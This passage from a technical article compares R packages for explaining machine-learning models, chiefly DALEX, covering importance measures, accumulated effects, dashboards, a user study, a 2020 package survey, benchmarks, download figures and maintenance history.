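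That protection disappears once a linear model includes interactions. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house values. Ordinary shuffling gave a zoning variable an importance of about 220, measured in squared error. The variance of the house values was only 84, so the model did worse on the shuffled rows than predicting the average value for every house would have. Restricting the shuffling to plausible values reduced the importance to 0.72, and other variables ranked highest. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and can't predict a value outside their range.

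Hooker and his co-authors recommend two main alternatives to ordinary permutation importance. One is to retrain the model without the variable, or with a shuffled copy of it, and measure the loss in accuracy. The other is to draw new values for the variable that are plausible given the other values in the row. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low after retraining, presumably because other variables carried much of the same information.

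These methods measure something different, though. In a simulation by Borgonovo and colleagues, the true importance of a variable fell from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with another rose from 0 to 0.9, although its coefficient stayed the same. The lower figure measures only the information that no other variable supplies. Two near-duplicates can therefore both look useless, even if the model would fail without the pair. Molnar and colleagues describe ordinary shuffling as true to the model and the conditional versions as true to the data. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model relies on postcode needs ordinary shuffling, with a warning that it can create impossible rows. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for a variable should retrain the model without it. DALEX can't do this automatically, because an explainer holds a fitted model but not the procedure that fitted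 it. The analyst has to train the second model and create a separate explainer for it.

### Accumulated effects and groups of variables

For profiles, DALEX offers accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative to partial dependence, with type = "accumulated". The method divides the variable's range into short intervals. For the interval from 40 to 50 m², it takes only the flats whose surface is in that range, predicts their prices with surface set to 40 and then to 50, and averages the differences. It then adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest:

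ALE_j(z) = Σ_k (1/n_k) · Σᵢ [f(row i, j = upper edge of k) − f(row i, j = lower edge of k)],

where k runs over the intervals up to z and i over the n_k rows in interval k. No flat's surface changes by more than the width of an interval, so the rows stay close to real ones. Using differences also keeps the effects of other variables out. Simply averaging the predictions for flats of about 50 m² would avoid impossible rows too, but the result would mix the effect of surface with that of having more rooms.

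According to R4DS's *Example*, notes on the textbook from an online reading group, the apartments forest's accumulated and partial dependence profiles for surface and number of rooms run parallel, which suggests that the forest is roughly additive in these variables. The impossible flats therefore barely distorted these two profiles. Drawing both types takes one extra line of code, and a difference in shape is a useful warning.

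Accumulated effects average out interactions just as partial dependence does, and Molnar and colleagues note that they can look odd even for simple linear models with interactions. They also wouldn't settle the disagreements in the Rashomon quartet. For a linear model without interactions, accumulated effects and partial dependence have exactly the same slope, so x₃ would still falsely appear to have a negative effect. Accumulated effects don't solve the problem for importance either. When Borgonovo and colleagues built two importance measures from the same intervals, one ranked the variables wrongly, and the other gave two highly correlated variables the same importance as uncorrelated ones.

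The simplest remedy for importance is to treat correlated variables as a group. If DALEX shuffles surface and number of rooms together, each flat receives both values from the same real flat, so six rooms in 20 m² can no longer occur. The triplot package, also part of DrWhy.AI, finds such groups by clustering the variables by correlation and shows how importance changes as the groups merge. However, a group's importance can't be divided among its variables. The groups should also be meaningful. Molnar and colleagues cite a study that used 1,821 smartphone measurements to predict personality, where categories such as app use and music listening were far easier to interpret than single measurements. Shuffling by group still produces some implausible rows if variables in different groups are correlated.

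Partial dependence plots can also be manipulated, since whoever chooses the reference data decides which artificial rows enter the average.

### Sharing the results

A complete comparison can involve dozens of charts. The modelStudio package computes local and global explanations in advance, adds plots of the data, and saves everything as one interactive HTML file. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) explain in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* that the file needs no server, so a colleague can open it without R or access to the model. Readers can rearrange the panels and use a menu to switch between observations, but only those the analyst selected beforehand.

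Arena removes that restriction by running live from Python, and it covers all the methods in the dalex package, including the fairness check. The check uses common measures, such as the false positive rate (the share of true negatives that a model wrongly labels positive), and adds a written summary. Biecek and his co-authors on the Python package demonstrate it by dividing the Titanic's passengers by sex and age. The check covers only differences between groups, not whether the model treats similar individuals alike.

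Baniecki and colleagues also tested whether seeing several explanations helps people judge a model. They trained a random forest to predict acute kidney injury in patients with COVID-19 and asked data scientists, from students to researchers, whether its prediction for each of 12 patients was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong, so always trusting the model would have given a score of 50%. For each patient, the questionnaire first showed a Break Down chart, then added a Ceteris Paribus profile of the variable with the largest contribution, and finally added Shapley values and a second profile. Participants could view global explanations throughout. The analysis used 30 completed questionnaires.

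| Share of answers | First screen | Third screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52.2% | 65.8% |
| "Definitely" yes or no | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% |

With one explanation, participants did little better than chance. The improvement is statistically significant, but part of it comes from people who stopped answering "I don't know", which counted as incorrect. Among those who answered yes or no, the share of correct answers rose from about 60% to 69%. The study had no control group that looked at the same chart three times, so extra time to think may explain some of the gain. The choice of patients may also have favoured the method, because three experts first rated 24 cases using all the explanations, and the researchers kept the 12 on which the experts agreed most.

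Participants' accuracy did not always improve as they saw more charts. It fell after the second screen for one patient and after the third for another. Of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the effort of analysing so many explanations. Participants followed a fixed questionnaire, so the study did not test whether people choose useful charts when they explore a dashboard on their own.

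## Choosing a package and measuring use

Other R packages compute most of the explanations described so far, so an analyst has to choose among them. In 2020 Maksymiuk and colleagues compared 27 packages in their *Landscape* survey, which they revised in March 2021. The speeds and version numbers it reports are out of date, but it still shows how the packages differ in design.

### How the survey chose and scored packages

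Maksymiuk and colleagues took the CRAN packages with at least 5,000 downloads from *Awesome Machine Learning Interpretability*, an online list kept by Patrick Hall. In July 2020 they also searched the description files of 15,993 CRAN packages for words such as "xai" and "explain". Many matches were irrelevant, including packages that explain HTTP codes, so they filtered the results by hand. They added six Python libraries, including shap and lime, for context.

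Two of the 27 packages hardly belong in the survey, since mcr compares measurement methods by regression and smbinning groups the values of variables for scoring models. Maksymiuk and colleagues kept both because they thought dropping packages from Hall's list on their own judgement would introduce bias. Smbinning was the most downloaded package in the survey, with 275,329 downloads, so the survey's download counts are a poor guide to interest in explaining models.

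In a footnote, they declare a potential conflict of interest because they wrote some of the packages. Of the 27 packages on their list, 13 belong to their own DrWhy.AI family. The scoring may matter more than this count, because they sorted methods into six tasks that match DALEX's own grid of functions, and only DALEX covered all six. No other package could compare the residuals of similar observations, which was one of the six tasks. Both iml and flashlight can measure the overall strength of interactions in a model, but the grid has no separate task for that.

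| Package | Tasks covered, of 6 | Modelling libraries supported without extra code, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| DALEX | 6 | 2 |
| DALEX with DALEXtra | 6 | 7 |
| flashlight | 5 | 0 |
| iml | 4 | 2 |
| modelStudio | 4 | 7 |

Most packages did much less than these. They typically showed which variables matter, either for one prediction or for the whole model. Nine could draw profiles for a whole model, but only five could for a single prediction.

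The seven modelling libraries were caret, mlr, mlr3 and parsnip (part of tidymodels) in R, keras and scikit-learn in Python, and h2o in Java. Twelve of the R packages worked with caret without extra code, but only DALEXtra and modelStudio did with mlr3, which was new at the time. flashlight needed extra code for all seven libraries, but this is a small drawback because the code is usually a short function that returns predictions, like the one that explain() accepts as predict_function. Python models take more effort because the user also has to connect R to Python.

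The survey also lists eight packages designed to show several models on one chart. All except flashlight come from the DrWhy.AI family.

### What the timings measured

Maksymiuk and colleagues timed DALEX, flashlight and iml on the same random forest, using the 2,207 rows of DALEX's Titanic data.

| Seconds | DALEX | flashlight | iml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4.59 | 5.64 | 8.86 |
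| SHAP, one prediction | 10.23 | 7.11 | 0.33 |
| Ceteris Paribus profile | 0.05 | 0.03 | 10.02 |
| Partial dependence profile | 2.99 | 3.18 | 11.28 |

iml was about 30 times faster than DALEX at SHAP mainly because it did less work. All three packages used 50 orders of the variables. For each order, DALEX and flashlight averaged over 50 rows of data, whereas iml used a single row per variable. Its estimates were therefore less stable, although all three charts looked similar. DALEX and flashlight also spend time storing the results for each order, which DALEX needs for its box plots. If iml's running time rises in proportion to the number of samples, 50 times as many would take about 16 seconds, longer than DALEX took.

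The amount of work also explains much of the difference for profiles. iml calculated a Ceteris Paribus curve for every passenger, while the other two calculated only one curve. For partial dependence, DALEX and flashlight limited the average to 1,000 rows, while iml used the whole dataset.

The importance charts are not fully comparable because the code measured the loss with AUC for DALEX and flashlight but with log loss for iml. Unlike AUC, log loss penalises probabilities that are confidently wrong, so iml could rank the variables differently even if it shuffled them identically.

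Ready-made reports took far longer than single charts. On a small dataset, modelStudio took about three minutes to build its dashboard, and randomForestExplainer took eight minutes to produce a report. Maksymiuk and colleagues warn that some explanations may be impossible to compute on large data, and that their benchmark gives only a rough idea of speed. Newer versions of DALEX, flashlight and iml have since come out, so readers who care about speed would get a better estimate by timing them on their own model.

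### Which package fits which job

DALEX, with DALEXtra where a model needs it, is the best choice when a project involves several models or several kinds of explanation. iml is better for measuring interactions across a whole model. It calculates Friedman's H-statistic, which estimates how much of a model's behaviour comes from interactions. It can also fit a surrogate tree, a small decision tree that imitates the model's predictions. iml's fast SHAP estimates are useful for a first look but need more samples before they go into a report. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a page on the CRAN package-tracking site R Observatory, dates the latest version of iml to February 2025. The package passed all of CRAN's checks in October 2026.

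flashlight suits weighted data. In a poll where some respondents stand for more people than others, unweighted averages describe the sample rather than the population. A DALEX explainer can store such weights, but Maksymiuk and colleagues describe flashlight as the only package in their survey that uses them when it computes explanations. In other respects the two are similar, and *Using flashlight*, the package's guide, credits DALEX as the inspiration.

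Michael Mayer, who develops flashlight, released version 1.0.0 in October 2025. According to R Observatory's *flashlight* page, this version phases out the package's own SHAP function and refers users to kernelshap or fastshap. CRAN archived fastshap in May 2026 because its maintainers had not fixed problems despite reminders, so kernelshap is now the safer option.

A dedicated package is also better for computing SHAP values for hundreds or thousands of predictions. For tree models, that package is treeshap. It needs no sampling, and Maksymiuk and colleagues called it the fastest implementation in R. It supports forests from ranger and randomForest and boosted trees from gbm, xgboost and lightgbm. Before comparing its results for a boosted classifier with DALEX's, users should check whether both are on the probability scale.

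treeshap has had an interruption, however. CRAN archived it on 17 December 2025 because of uncorrected problems, according to a check log from win-builder (2026), a service that tests R packages. Mayer took over as maintainer, and Mayer, Komisarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *treeshap*, returned it to CRAN on 24 April.

The kernelshap package, also by Mayer, handles other models. It computes exact values when there are few variables. Otherwise it samples until the standard errors are small enough, whereas DALEX's ordinary SHAP method stops after a fixed number of variable orderings. R Observatory's *kernelshap* page also lists support for case weights and for models with several outputs. A companion package, shapviz, draws the charts. CRAN reported no problems with either package in January 2026.

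DALEX version 2.5.2, from July 2025, added functions such as predict_parts_kernel_shap() that return kernelshap's estimates. DALEX now installs kernelshap automatically.

### Stars and downloads

The usual measures suggest that DALEX has grown since the survey.

| | March 2021 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 796 | 1,489 |
| CRAN downloads | 99,688 | 108,900 in the past year |

The two download figures are almost equal but probably cover different periods. Maksymiuk and colleagues do not state the period for theirs, but it looks like a total since 2018. Installing DALEX in 2020 also installed ingredients and iBreakDown automatically, yet the survey gives those packages only 58,454 and 55,192 downloads, fewer than for DALEX. The gap makes sense if DALEX's figure includes the year before the other two existed. In that case, DALEX averaged about 32,000 downloads a year up to March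 2021 and now gets more than three times as many each year.

Biecek's package is gaining stars more slowly, though. It gained 53 in the year to October 2026, compared with about 140 a year between March 2021 and October 2025. Downloads averaged about 6,500 a month over the latest 90 days, compared with 9,100 a month over the whole year.

CRAN figures also leave out Python users. In a month around August 2025, the R version of DALEX had 7,741 downloads, and the Python version had 27,099 from PyPI, Python's package archive. GitHub stars can't be used to compare the two groups because both versions share one repository.

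Downloads are even harder to interpret for the supporting packages. Biecek lists *ingredients*, iBreakDown and kernelshap as requirements of DALEX 2.5.4, so R installs any that are missing. R Observatory's *ingredients* page shows 95,700 downloads in a year, and Gosiewska and Biecek's iBreakDown had 97,300. Both are close to DALEX's own total, which suggests that most came from people installing DALEX. Adding the packages' downloads together would count each of these people several times.

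kernelshap is a good example of this effect. In mid-2024, before DALEX required it, it had 1,017 downloads in a month, according to Ecosyste.ms' *kernelshap* page, part of an index of open-source software. It now averages more than 10,000. At 126,700, its yearly total is higher than DALEX's, so DALEX can't account for all of it, but few of the new downloads need reflect a deliberate choice of kernelshap.

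Eighteen other packages require DALEX directly and install it automatically, while only two require iml, which had 82,200 downloads in the same period. DALEX's lead over iml may therefore be smaller among people who chose one or the other than it is in total downloads. flashlight had only 6,400 downloads, which reflects how few people know or need it rather than the quality of its explanations.

Even deliberate downloads don't measure the number of users, because the count also rises when someone reinstalls their packages after upgrading R or when a server rebuilds its software every night. Counting scripts comes closer to measuring actual use. R-universe, a service that builds and indexes R packages, counts about 1,300 scripts that use DALEX.

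Two textbooks on popular modelling frameworks also cover DALEX. In *Tidy Modeling with R*, Max Kuhn and Julia Silge use DALEXtra to explain models of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The mlr3 book, *Applied Machine Learning Using mlr3 in R*, covers DALEX alongside iml, but Biecek co-wrote that chapter, so the chapter is weaker evidence of independent adoption.

None of these figures shows whether an explanation changed anyone's decision or exposed a faulty model. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes Biecek's package, but the entry had no use cases. The OECD does not vet the entries, so inclusion is not an endorsement.

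### Releases and archived packages

DALEX had no new release between January 2023 and July 2025. Biecek and his colleagues have published three since then, most recently version 2.5.4 in July 2026, which passes CRAN's checks on all 13 test systems. By June 2026, Biecek and Hubert Baniecki had made more than three-quarters of the commits (recorded changes to the code).

The supporting packages change less often. ingredients was last updated in January 2023, iBreakDown in late 2023, and modelStudio in February 2023, as R Observatory's *Piotr Piątyszek* page shows. Old code can still work well if the methods are settled, but changes in other software can break it. In December 2025, DALEXtra and EIX each failed CRAN's checks on 8 of 13 systems. A January 2026 release adapted DALEXtra to a changed interface in xgboost, according to R-universe's *NEWS* (2026). By March, CRAN reported that both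 packages passed again.

Updates to a supporting package can also change DALEX's results. Version 2.3.0 of ingredients began treating integer variables as categorical, which affects the profiles from predict_profile() and model_profile(). Anyone who needs to reproduce a chart later should record the versions of ingredients and iBreakDown as well as DALEX.

CRAN has archived or removed some packages in the family. It archived xspliner, one of the tools for building simpler models, in September 2022, according to R Observatory's *xspliner* page. It archived triplot, which groups correlated variables, in November 2025. Users can still download old versions of both from the archive, but the ordinary install command no longer finds them. CRAN has removed survxai, a package for survival models, and MI2DataLab's *survxai* page directs users to its successor, survex.

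Of the 13 family packages in the 2020 survey, survxai is the only one missing from CRAN's 2026 listings. But five of the other 12 still have the same version number as in March 2021: live, modelDown, randomForestExplainer, shapper and vivo. Maksymiuk and colleagues took a package's presence on CRAN as proof that someone was maintaining it. For these five, being listed shows only that CRAN has not found a problem serious enough to remove them.

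The DrWhy repository on GitHub presents the family as a whole but is not a reliable guide to what is current. Ecosyste.ms' *DrWhy* page, last synced in July 2024, lists the repository's latest change as February 2023, before CRAN archived triplot and DALEX began using kernelshap. Each package's CRAN page is a better place to check before starting a project.
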